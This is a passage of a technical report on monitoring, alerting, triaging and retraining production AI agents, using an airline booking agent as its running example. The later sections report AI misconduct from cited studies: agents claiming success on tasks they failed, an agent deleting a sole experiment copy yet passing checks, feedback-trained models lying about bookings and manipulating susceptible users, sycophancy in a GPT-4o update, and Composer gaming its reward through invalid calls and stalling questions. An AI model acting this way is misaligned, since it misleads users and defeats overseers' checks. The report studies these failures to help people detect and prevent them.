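Running a full test set can be slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) measures how well part of a benchmark can predict the full score. The benchmark has 519 questions, takes about three hours to run, and tests a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. She and Lin used the earlier half of 574 past runs, which spanned 52 days, to choose questions and the later half to test the predictions.

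| Method, with 200 questions | Average error in the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Random questions | 1.8 points |
| A fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 1.4 points |
| Questions chosen one by one from the answers so far | 1.0 point |

The last row is for the more elaborate of two adaptive methods, but Meta deployed fixed sets of 100 to 400 questions. To build each set, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal bands and took the middle question from each band. A fixed set is simpler to run in parallel, and because the questions stay the same, engineers can see exactly which results changed. A team could also use a fixed set for the paired test.

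She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed. This gave a larger error even when the agent answered 69% of the questions. Reusing old results is also a poor basis for an alert, because it assumes that the agent still answers correctly the questions it used to get right.

An average error of 1.4 points doesn't show how often a short test misses a decline or raises a false alarm, and She and Lin didn't measure either. They recommend running the full benchmark periodically and reselecting the questions after major changes to the agent.

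Fixed tests miss faults that affect only real customers. Google warns that if a team mixes artificial requests with live ones, successful tests can hide customers' failures. The airline should therefore keep test sessions out of its live success rate. It can also test the agent on a separate set of recent cases. *AI in SRE* describes nightly tests of Google's operations agents on a rolling collection of recent incidents. A rolling set stays closer to current work, but its score may change only because the incidents are different.

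### Quality in service agreements

In a service level agreement, a supplier promises a customer to meet certain targets, usually for availability and speed. Some researchers want to extend these agreements to the quality of an agent's work.

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a machine-readable language for service-level agreements for AI agents. Each metric can include a measure of its uncertainty. The language can also express drift, defined as a metric's average over the latest window minus its average over the previous one. But the worked example only requires the agent to start responding within one second on average. Jouneaux and Cabot have discussed the quality categories with industrial partners but have not yet formally tested them on real projects.

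The drift metric would also miss a slow decline. If an agent loses half a point every week for 20 weeks, each comparison shows only that half point, although the total loss is ten points. An agreement should therefore compare quality with a fixed baseline.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) sets terms for each task instead. Before the agent starts, an operator specifies a deadline and a condition that a program can check. An independent program then monitors the result and returns one of three verdicts: fulfilled, violated or not determined. The verdict remains "violated" even if the agent achieves the result after the deadline.

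In a test on a live data service, agents using seven different models had 30 seconds to copy a file to another site. In 23 of 56 runs without an artificial fault, the agents missed the deadline or never copied the file, but they reported success in 21 of those 23. In a separate set of 112 runs, half with an artificial delay, the program withheld the agent's report until it had confirmed the result, and waited or started another attempt if necessary. It accepted 109 runs as complete, and later checks contradicted none of them. For the two models with detailed billing, using the program added 5% to 17% to model costs.

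This is a much better basis for a contract than the agent's own report, but the promise covers only what the program checks. In the copying task, the program checked only the file's size, not its contents. A contract also has to specify who is responsible for a failure. The records showed the service's part in only 37 of the 55 runs with a known artificial delay, because the agent never made a valid request in the other 18.

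Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that verdicts on single tasks could feed into an error budget. For smaller customers, an agent could then miss its target by chance. If a supplier promises 85% good sessions and its agent truly achieves 87%, the agent would still miss the target about one month in six for a customer with 200 sessions a month. The agreement needs a longer period or a stated margin for error, as well as a rule for unknown sessions. Otherwise, the supplier could owe money because of bad luck, or avoid paying by leaving failures unconfirmed.

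### Should the error budget control autonomy?

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose adjusting an agent's autonomy to its remaining error budget. With 4,000 sessions in four weeks and a target of 85%, the booking agent's budget would be 600 sessions that fall short. While much of the budget remains, the agent may do more by itself. As the budget shrinks, people review more of the agent's decisions, and once the budget is used up, the agent gets no additional autonomy.

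This makes the consequences of poor performance clear before anything goes wrong, and an agent's owner can't simply argue for an exception. Telukunta and colleagues' empirical studies cover published failures, available tools and the state of current deployments, but they don't test whether adjusting autonomy this way reduces harm.

The rule could also restore autonomy too soon. Suppose a fault raises bad sessions to 20%, and the airline responds by having staff approve every flight change. Staff catch most of the mistakes, so bad sessions fall to 5% and the budget recovers. The agent then regains its autonomy even though the fault remains. To avoid this, the airline should judge the agent on its proposals before staff correct them. It should also restrict only the tasks that have become worse, since a fault in refunds is no reason for staff to approve every seat change.

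Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, sets a default target of 99.5% of tasks succeeding. It issues a warning at a burn rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10, meaning that tasks are failing at 2 or 10 times the rate the target allows. When the error budget, the total number of failures allowed, runs out, the default response is to send an alert, but the
 draft also includes options to freeze new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a similar limit of five weighted failures per 1,000 requests for customer-facing systems. An agent with 10% bad sessions would have a burn rate of 20 under Microsoft's default, so the critical alert would never stop. A target like this is useful for deciding whether to launch an agent, but it can't show whether a launched agent has become worse.

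The draft's formula for the burn rate mistakenly divides the budget by the number of seconds in the period. As a result, an agent that fails exactly as often as allowed over 30 days would have a burn rate of 2,592,000 instead of 1. Leaving out that division fixes the error.

The draft's circuit breaker keeps a running sum, adding 1 for each failure and subtracting 1 for each success, and cuts off an agent when the sum reaches 5. The sum tends to rise only when more than half of the tasks fail, so it is suitable for detecting a sudden collapse but not a gradual decline.

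Google's use of error budgets is more cautious. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, its operations agents go through a risk check before each action, and the affected service's budget is one input, along with current incidents, ongoing deployments and the time of day. Agents need human approval at first and gain autonomy in levels as they prove reliable. This seems a better model for the airline, because a healthy budget is weak evidence that a particular refund is safe.

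### An alert policy

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends paging someone only about an urgent problem that they can act on and that users already notice or soon will. People can respond urgently only a few times a day before they tire. Engineers on Bigtable, one of Google's storage systems, once got so many alerts that they often missed problems affecting users. They temporarily relaxed their performance target and turned off email alerts, which gave them time to fix the underlying faults.

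The following policy is a proposal for a booking agent with 1,000 sessions a week, normally 10% of them bad:

| What happens | When the alert fires | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records show severe harm, such as a charge without consent or the disclosure of another passenger's details | One session | Page |
| Quality collapses | 10 of the last 20 checked sessions are bad | Page |
| The agent stops working | No sessions in two normally busy hours | Page |
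| Quality declines gradually | The running sum reaches 60 | Ticket |
| One slice becomes worse | A weekly test is significant at 0.1% | Ticket |
| A fixed test set shows a decline | The paired test gives a p-value below 1% | Ticket, and no release until someone has investigated |
| Evidence goes missing | The share of unknown sessions doubles | Ticket |

A single severe session justifies paging an engineer, because the same fault may be harming other customers and the engineer can turn off the payment tool or restore the previous version. Telukunta and colleagues also want the most severe signals to skip the usual escalation chain. Payment or access records should trigger the page, rather than a model judge, because a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate might send about 50 false pages a week.

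The collapse rule counts sessions instead of hours, so it works at night as well as on busy days. If sessions are independent and 10% are bad, it should cause less than one false page every two years. If every session is bad, it fires within ten sessions.

The alert for missing sessions is necessary because an agent that has stopped working produces no sessions, good or bad. Microsoft's draft, for example, sets the burn rate to 0 when there are no events, so a stopped agent would look healthy.

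Severe harm is sometimes discovered late. Suppose a customer reports that the agent charged their card without consent ten days ago. If the airline is still running the same version of the agent, the fault may still be active, so the report should page someone. If a later version has already fixed the fault, a ticket is enough to arrange the refund and look for other affected customers.

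## How are flagged sessions triaged?

Triage starts when an alert fires or a detector flags a session. It involves deciding which sessions to read first, finding what caused each failure and choosing what to do about it. Reviewers' time is usually the main limit.

Suppose an airline's booking agent has 10,000 sessions a day, of which 2%, or 200, are severely bad. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 160 of those 200. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800 sessions, which adds 490 false alarms. Reviewers therefore get 650 flagged sessions a day, of which about one in four is severely bad.

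| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per day | Really severe | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 95% | 650 | 160 | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| 80% | 99% | 258 | 160 | 62% |

When bad sessions are rare, better specificity saves far more work than better sensitivity.

A judge's precision on a test set full of failures doesn't carry over to live traffic. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of agent runs. On 600 software tasks, about half of them failures, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, and 61% of the runs it flagged had failed. These figures imply it also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. With the same error rates, it would flag about 5,500 of the airline's 10,000 sessions, and only 3% of the flagged sessions would be severely bad.

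Reading is slow too. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, annotated 170 failed runs by hand, averaging 20 to 24 minutes each. At 20 minutes each, 650 sessions would take 217 hours a day, or 36 people reading for six hours. Reviewers can dismiss many false alarms, though, by quickly checking the booking and payment records. If that takes two minutes per session, checking all 650 takes 22 hours and reading the 160 real cases in full takes another 53, which would require about 13 people.

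### What to read first

A detector's score estimates how likely a session is to be bad, not how much harm it did. Reviewers also need to consider severity, reversibility, the number of people affected and whether the fault is new. One possible order for four flagged sessions is:

| Order | What the agent did | Can the airline undo it? | Customers affected | Known fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
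| 1 | Showed a passenger someone else's passport number | No | Unknown | No |
| 2 | Booked the wrong Thursday for a customer who flies tomorrow | Only until the flight leaves | One | Yes |
| 3 | Charged more than the customer had agreed to pay | Yes, with a refund | Perhaps dozens | No |
| 4 | Quoted an old baggage allowance | Yes, with a message | Hundreds | Yes |

Flagged sessions should be ranked by severity first, then by the other factors when severity is similar. If the airline added up points instead, hundreds of trivial errors could outrank one passport disclosure. Reversibility matters because errors can often be reversed only before a deadline, as with the booking for the wrong Thursday. Novelty matters because a new fault may be the first of many, while staff may only need to count and repair further cases of a fault they already understand.

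### Reading sessions that nobody flagged

The detector in the example misses 40 severe sessions a day among the 9,350 it doesn't flag. If reviewers read 50 unflagged sessions at random each day, they will find a severe one about every five days. They would find more by reading flagged sessions, but a random sample of unflagged ones is the only way to learn how much the detector misses. After 60 days, they would have found about 13 severe cases in 3,000 sessions, enough for a rough estimate. A sample of 300 is too small, because even if it contains no severe case, the detector could still be missing more than 90 a day.

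These sessions need a full reading because their results may look fine even when the agent acted unsafely. Rahman and colleagues audited agent runs, including some that had passed their outcome check, and found 65 unsafe actions. A keyword search missed 77% of them, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and still passed the check.

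Tools can also fail without returning an error. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system whose profile service began timing out and returned old or default values. As a result, the system wrongly approved some requests while its logs showed no failures. Pandey gives no figures for how often this happens.

The airline can also read extra sessions in which the agent took payments or cancelled bookings. It should report these separately from the random sample, because they would otherwise distort the estimate of missed cases.

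### From one flag to a fix

The overcharged customer's ticket included a flight on a partner airline. The agent quoted a change fee of €40, the customer agreed, and the payment tool charged €60.

The reviewer first confirms the label. The payment record shows €60 but the customer agreed to €40 in the chat, so the agent broke a hard constraint and the session is bad. If the customer had accepted €60 in a later message, the reviewer would record a false alarm, which helps the airline measure and improve the detector.

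Next, the reviewer works backwards from the charge to the first faulty step. The agent took the €40 from a help article that nobody had updated since the partner raised its fee, so the error entered when the agent read the article. Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure that the agent doesn't recover from, which is a useful rule here. If the agent had first offered the wrong Thursday and then corrected itself, that earlier mistake wouldn't explain the charge.

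The reviewer then searches for similar sessions by comparing quoted fees with charges. Suppose this finds 37 overcharges among 400 partner bookings, 29 of them in unflagged sessions. Searching for the fault itself works better than grouping sessions by topic. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand and found four patterns that recurred across models and tasks. In one, agents replaced something they couldn't find with a plausible alternative. A booking agent might do this with a passenger's name in one session and an airport in another.

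After that, the reviewer assigns a cause:

| Cause | How it could lead to the wrong fee | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The agent saw the right fee and misread it | Add a check or try another model |
| Instructions | The prompt told the agent to quote the standard fee for every ticket | Rewrite the prompt |
| Tool | The payment tool accepted a charge above the agreed amount | Make the tool reject it |
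| Knowledge source | The help article was out of date | Correct the article |
| Infrastructure | The partner's system was down, so the agent got old data | Repair the connection and show the error |
| User request | The customer gave the wrong ticket type | Ask the customer to confirm it |

A failure can have more than one cause. In this case, the article was wrong and the tool failed to stop the charge. A written list of causes may also help models diagnose failures. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) reports that giving models a detailed list of failure types improved their accuracy at locating failures by about 15% on one benchmark.

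The mix of causes varies between services, so an operator can't rely on another's figures. In Barke and colleagues' sample, missing information from the user caused a third of 39 failures by a retail agent, and system failures caused 3%. For a cloud-incident agent, misread tool results caused a third of 42 failures, and system failures caused 14%.

The reviewer can test the suspected cause by correcting the article in a test copy of the system and rerunning the session. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, DoVer, which changes a suspect message, instruction or plan, then reruns the rest of the work to see whether the result changes. The reviewer needs to rerun the session several times both with and without the change, because results vary by chance.

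The airline should first refund all 37 customers and send partner tickets to staff until the fault is fixed. It should then correct the article and make the payment tool reject any charge above the agreed fee.

Finally, someone checks that the fix worked. The airline reruns the 37 requests in the test system, along with its usual test set in case the change broke something else. Then it lets the agent handle partner tickets again and compares fees with charges in live sessions, which is a much stronger test than waiting for complaints to stop. About 9% of partner bookings had the fault before the fix, so if the fix had done nothing, the chance of 50 correct charges in a row would be less than 1%.

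### TRACE, Amazon's triage system

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system that automates much of triage. One program detects dissatisfied users, a second finds the source of the problem, and a third proposes a change for a person to approve. The system looks for faults in the material an agent relies on, such as its system prompt, tool descriptions, knowledge base and written procedures.

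#### Signals of dissatisfaction

A language model looks for eight signals in the session and gives its confidence in each. TRACE multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight:

| Signal | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| A tool call fails | 1.0 |
| The user corrects the agent | 1.0 |
| The user rephrases, repeats a request or asks for clarification | 0.8 |
| The user is frustrated, the conversation drifts off topic, or the user gives up | 0.5 |

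TRACE scores a session by its highest weighted signal value, so several weak signals count no more than the strongest of them. It analyses the session further if the score reaches 0.7 or if any tool call failed.

Zhao and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of abandonment, where a user gives up. In the table, it has a weight of 0.5 and needs another signal to trigger further analysis. Elsewhere, they class it as an explicit signal with a weight of 1.0, alongside a thumbs-down, and say that explicit signals always trigger analysis.

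Leaving abruptly is too ambiguous to count as explicit dissatisfaction. A customer who writes "forget it" gives much clearer evidence than one who closes the window. If 15% of the airline's 10,000 daily sessions ended abruptly, counting them as dissatisfaction would send 1,500 sessions a day for analysis, more than twice as many as the detector in the opening example flags.

Tool errors are not user feedback. If each session has eight tool calls and each call independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 8% of sessions will contain an error, and the agent may recover from most of these errors before the user notices. It would be better to record tool errors separately and prioritize those the agent didn't recover from.

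#### Tracing the error backwards

TRACE first records the difference between what the user expected and what the agent did. It then gives a model the trace in reverse order, from the final answer to the original request. The model looks for the earliest step whose output contains the error but whose input doesn't, since later steps only passed the error on.

In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, an employee asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent's procedure requires a special review only above $50,000, but a newer policy has lowered the threshold to $25,000. All five tool calls succeed, and the agent approves the standard process. Two database records contain warnings that the purchase needs review, but the procedure doesn't tell the agent to check them. The employee complains after an internal audit. TRACE attributes the error to the outdated procedure and treats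 the missed warnings as consequences of it.

This method relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning, where it may name the document behind each decision. If the agent names no source, or the wrong one, the error is harder to trace.

#### Checking before proposing a fix

The third program checks whether the suspected source is at fault. It opens the document, searches for a more authoritative one, compares them and looks for related material that may need the same change. It then recommends creating, updating or deleting something, or doing nothing. TRACE chose the right kind of change for 83% of faults in knowledge-base content with this step and 33% without it. A user's correction alone often doesn't show whether the right information is missing or out of date.

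TRACE gives high priority to verified problems that affect many users, and low priority to cases it can't verify, which it passes to a person. An airline should make an exception for unverified cases that could involve severe harm. A possible passport disclosure, for example, needs urgent attention because nobody yet knows whether it happened.

#### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested TRACE on 60 synthetic sessions with a planted fault and 15 without one.

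| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the step where the error began | 72.7% | 59–85% |
| Had that step among its top three | 85% | 73–95% |
| Chose the right kind of change | 96% | 87–100% |
| Chose the right kind of change and the right file | 82% | 69–92% |

The 82%, which Zhao and colleagues call "fix effectiveness", is the share of proposed fixes that matched the expected answer. They didn't apply the fixes and rerun the agent. The 82% can exceed the 72.7% because the third program often found the right change even when the second had blamed the wrong step. The 72.7% may come from fewer than 60 sessions, since 43 correct answers out of 60 would be 71.7% and 44 would be 73.3%.

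The detector separated all 60 faulty sessions from the 15 fault-free ones, but so did a model that was asked only whether the user was dissatisfied. The test was therefore too easy to show whether the weights help. Because only 15 sessions were fault-free, the detector's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%.

Synthetic sessions don't test the hardest parts of triage. Each faulty session had one known fault in the agent's material and a user who showed dissatisfaction, but real customers may say nothing or be wrong themselves. The six fault types didn't include a model that misreads correct information or a service that returns old data. On ten of the longer sessions, with 14 or 15 steps, TRACE found the right step in only 40%.

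### How well other methods find the faulty step

Other studies suggest that natural failures are harder to diagnose than planted ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on Who&When and on a successor with planted errors. Their own method, which maps how later steps use earlier ones, was the most accurate on both. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected much longer natural failures.

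| Study | Failed runs | Exact step found by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60 synthetic, up to 16 steps | 73% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with planted errors | 76–80% |
| Deng and colleagues | 184 natural, about 22 steps on average | 49–53% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 306 software tasks | 27% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 541 computer-use tasks | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 natural, about 156 steps on average | 24% |

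The studies differ in their tasks, models and definitions of the faulty step, so the table is not a ranking. For example, Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, even if the agent later recovers from it. Still, Deng and colleagues' method did much worse on natural failures than on planted ones, which is a good reason not to expect TRACE to reach 73% on live traffic.

People often disagree about the exact step where a run went wrong as well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators labelling the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often, with a kappa of 0.73, but in about 43% of failed runs they found no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. A triage form should let reviewers record that a failure was gradual instead of making them choose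 a step.

A larger or newer model isn't necessarily more accurate. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that switching to GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve accuracy. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on labelled failures, and it located first mistakes better than much larger general-purpose models.

A model's suggestion can save a reviewer time even when it misses the exact step where a run went wrong. On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 found that step in 22% of failed runs but came within three steps in 49%. Wrong suggestions may also tend to be too late. When the diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) chose the wrong step, its choice was too late 81% of the time, often because it picked the point where the damage became visible. A reviewer who starts from a model's suggestion should therefore check the earlier steps first.

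Finding the step where an error occurred doesn't establish its cause. On planted errors, Deng and colleagues' method identified the error type in only 34% to 41% of runs, so a person should confirm the cause before anyone changes the agent.

### How triage improves the definitions

Reviewers will find sessions that the definitions don't cover. Suppose a customer accepts a fee of "about €40" and the agent charges €42. One reviewer might decide the customer consented to the charge, while another counts it as a broken constraint. The metric's owner settles the disagreement, and the case goes into the labelling guide with the reason for the decision. Barke and colleagues refined their failure categories similarly, by reviewing cases where annotators disagreed.

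Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs from their benchmark, some because nobody could resolve the ambiguity. An airline should instead keep such sessions in its success rate, labeled as unknown until someone improves the definition or finds more evidence.

Recurring causes can become new slices. After the overcharging fault, the airline could track partner tickets separately, so that it notices the next error in their fees sooner. It should also drop slices that are no longer useful, to keep the tests on the others sensitive.

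The airline shouldn't choose slices from flagged sessions alone, because the detector catches some faults more often than others. Suppose wrong fees and wrong dates each cause 100 severe sessions a day, and the detector catches 95 of the wrong fees but only 65 of the wrong dates. Wrong fees would then make up 59% of the confirmed cases, even though both faults are equally common. The random sample of unflagged sessions can reveal this difference and may also include faults that the detector never catches.

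## What happens when session labels are used to improve the agent?

Triage fixes the problem behind one bad session. An airline can also use all of its session labels to improve its booking agent. It can edit the agent's instructions and tools, choose sessions as examples for the model to learn from, or turn the labels into rewards. Wrong labels do more harm here than on a dashboard, because they change how the agent behaves.

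### Three uses of a label

To edit an agent's instructions or tools, an engineer needs to know why a session was bad. The label alone doesn't show which line of the prompt to change, so Amazon's TRACE looks for the source of an error before it proposes a fix.

Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates a variant that stores lessons for the agent to look up. A retail agent reported 11,450 orders for 2025 instead of the correct 10,891 because it had counted test orders. The user gave a thumbs-down and wrote that the count looked too high. A model processed the comment together with the trace, identified test orders as a possible cause and generated a question about whether they should count. Someone who knew the data said no, and the agent now retrieves that rule when it is relevant. For a different period, it gave the correct 5,451 orders, while the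 agent without the lesson gave 5,734. Snowflake reports that its three stored lessons also helped on 33 new questions, but the company invented both the data and the missing rules. The main advantage is that a person approves each lesson. A mistaken thumbs-down takes a few minutes to review, and the operator can delete a bad lesson later.

Sessions used as training examples have to meet a higher standard. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the text it receives, so every step has to be worth imitating. A session in which the agent correctly guessed the €40 fee may have a good outcome, but it would teach the model to guess. Some methods instead train on pairs of replies, one to prefer and one to avoid, so the label only has to correctly identify the better reply.

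In reinforcement learning, a program turns each result into a number called a reward, and training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. This requires many labels quickly, for failures as well as successes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions in live sessions. One cycle uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) and takes only about five hours, including a run through test suites to catch regressions, so nobody can check the labels one by one.

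### Which step earned the credit?

Suppose a booking session has twelve steps and the agent picks the wrong Thursday at the fifth. A low reward for the whole session discourages all twelve steps, including the correct fee quote. Over many sessions, the effect on correct fee quotes partly cancels out, because they also appear in sessions with high rewards. But the longer the sessions are, the more of them it takes to identify the one bad choice.

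Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that in runs of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the final reward hardly changes if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. For that turn only, Cursor then trains the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards those it had with the hint.

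This works well for a missing tool because the error message marks the faulty step. Choosing the wrong Thursday produces no error message. The best methods found the exact faulty step in only about a quarter to a half of runs in the studies of natural failures described earlier. A hint placed at the wrong turn would train the agent to change something it had done correctly.

### Random and systematic errors

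Suppose each label flips at random with probability e, whatever the agent did. If s is the agent's true success rate, its measured rate counts the successes that kept their label and the failures that lost theirs:

**measured rate = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = e + (1 − 2e)s**

When the airline compares two versions of the agent, the e at the front cancels out:

**measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference**

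The difference shrinks but keeps its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The last column below shows how many sessions per version are needed to detect the difference, using the same 5% significance level and 80% power as the alert calculations.

| Labels that flip | Better version | Worse version | Difference | Sessions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 70% | 10 points | about 290 |
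| 10% | 74% | 66% | 8 points | about 510 |
| 30% | 62% | 58% | 4 points | about 2,350 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None | No number is enough |

Random error therefore increases the amount of data needed. This fits Jackson and colleagues' experience that training on live reactions is noisy and needs large batches before it shows progress. If failures and successes have different error rates, the factor becomes sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the sign still holds if those rates are the same for both versions.

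Systematic error in session labels depends on what the agent does, and it can make the worse of two agents score higher. Suppose one agent fails in 20% of sessions, and customers complain about 90% of those failures. Complaints follow 18% of sessions, so the agent scores 82% on "no complaint". A second agent fails in 30% of sessions but hides its failures, so customers complain about only 20% of them. Complaints follow 6% of sessions, and the agent scores 94%. Customers would have to complain about more than 60% of the second agent's failures for this metric to rank the two correctly.

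More data only makes the airline more confident in the wrong ranking. Using the labels for training is worse than using them on a dashboard to compare existing agents, because reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that gets a higher reward, and an agent can get one by hiding failures.

### When user ratings become rewards

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant's tool returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the tool call and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error.

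The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, which this report calls a false success. In other conversations, it acted as if it had never called the tool, or questioned whether the user should travel at all.

When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Problem behaviour also appeared when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

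Few users need to be susceptible for this to happen. When the model gave therapy-style advice, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random sessions would have a 36% chance of seeing none of those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change.

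These are small, old models, and the users were also language models. But the central weakness of the booking test is realistic, since an airline's customers can't see tool calls either.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users soon saw a milder version of the problem. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

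The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

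It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the ratings.

#### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta varied the weight of a user signal while keeping the rest of the training the same (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The signal was the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the company's chatbot. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then added its prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, each version answered at least a million prompts.

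| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

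About 0.1% of replies got a heart to begin with, so the 28% rise amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. That gain seems too small to justify a 16% fall in helpfulness, and the lower weight looks more reasonable.

Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because people rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

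### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Systematic error can also come from the rules for which sessions count. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, as an analyst might drop corrupted records. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples produced no negative reward.

Suppose a success gets a reward of +1 and a failure gets −1. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, trying yields an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a discarded session effectively yields 0. Making a broken call that gets the session discarded therefore yields a higher average reward than trying on any task where the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

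In a second, less obvious case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

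An airline could easily make the same mistakes. If it excludes sessions handed over to staff from training, the agent can avoid penalties by handing over every difficult request. If it penalizes wrong bookings but not delays, the agent can avoid booking anything by repeatedly asking for the booking reference.

### When one metric both trains and monitors

Suppose the airline trains its agent on "no complaint" and also tracks the complaint-free rate on its dashboard. The agent could move from the first pattern in the complaint example to the second. The complaint-free rate would then rise from 82% to 94% while the true success rate fell from 80% to 70%. The complaint rate was weak evidence of quality before training, but afterward it also reflects how well the agent avoids complaints.

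A model judge has the same weakness, even if the airline corrects for its errors. The judge in the earlier correction example, with a specificity of 95%, flagged 12.5% of sessions when 10% were bad. Suppose the airline now rewards the agent for sessions that this judge passes, and training removes many of the failures the judge detects but adds some that it misses. If 12% of sessions are now bad and the judge catches only 30% of them, it flags 8% of sessions. If the airline still uses the old error rates, the correction formula gives an estimate of 4% bad sessions instead of 12%.

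OpenAI's A/B tests had part of this problem, because the company had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards, and it lists the same ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. Users in the test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the checks before release specifically tracked flattery. The better evidence came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

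At Meta, the heart predictor served both as a reward and as a way to forecast how users would respond to a new model. Its forecasts correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in heart reactions across ten model versions. But Han and colleagues calculated that correlation for models they had not directly trained to earn hearts, so it doesn't show how well the predictor works for models trained that way. They recommend using the predictor to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

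A metric can shape an agent even if it is never used as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a switch to another reinforcement-learning method because the new method produced more user engagement in A/B tests. When developers choose a method for its effect on engagement, high engagement becomes weaker evidence that the product has improved in other ways.

### The case for noisy feedback at scale

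Some of the best results come from noisy feedback. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on what programmers at Tencent Cloud did with its suggestions. When the model proposed code at the cursor, the system recorded the text before and after that point. Once the programmer moved to another file or changed the surrounding text, the system treated whatever code was then between the two recorded passages as the answer the model should have given.

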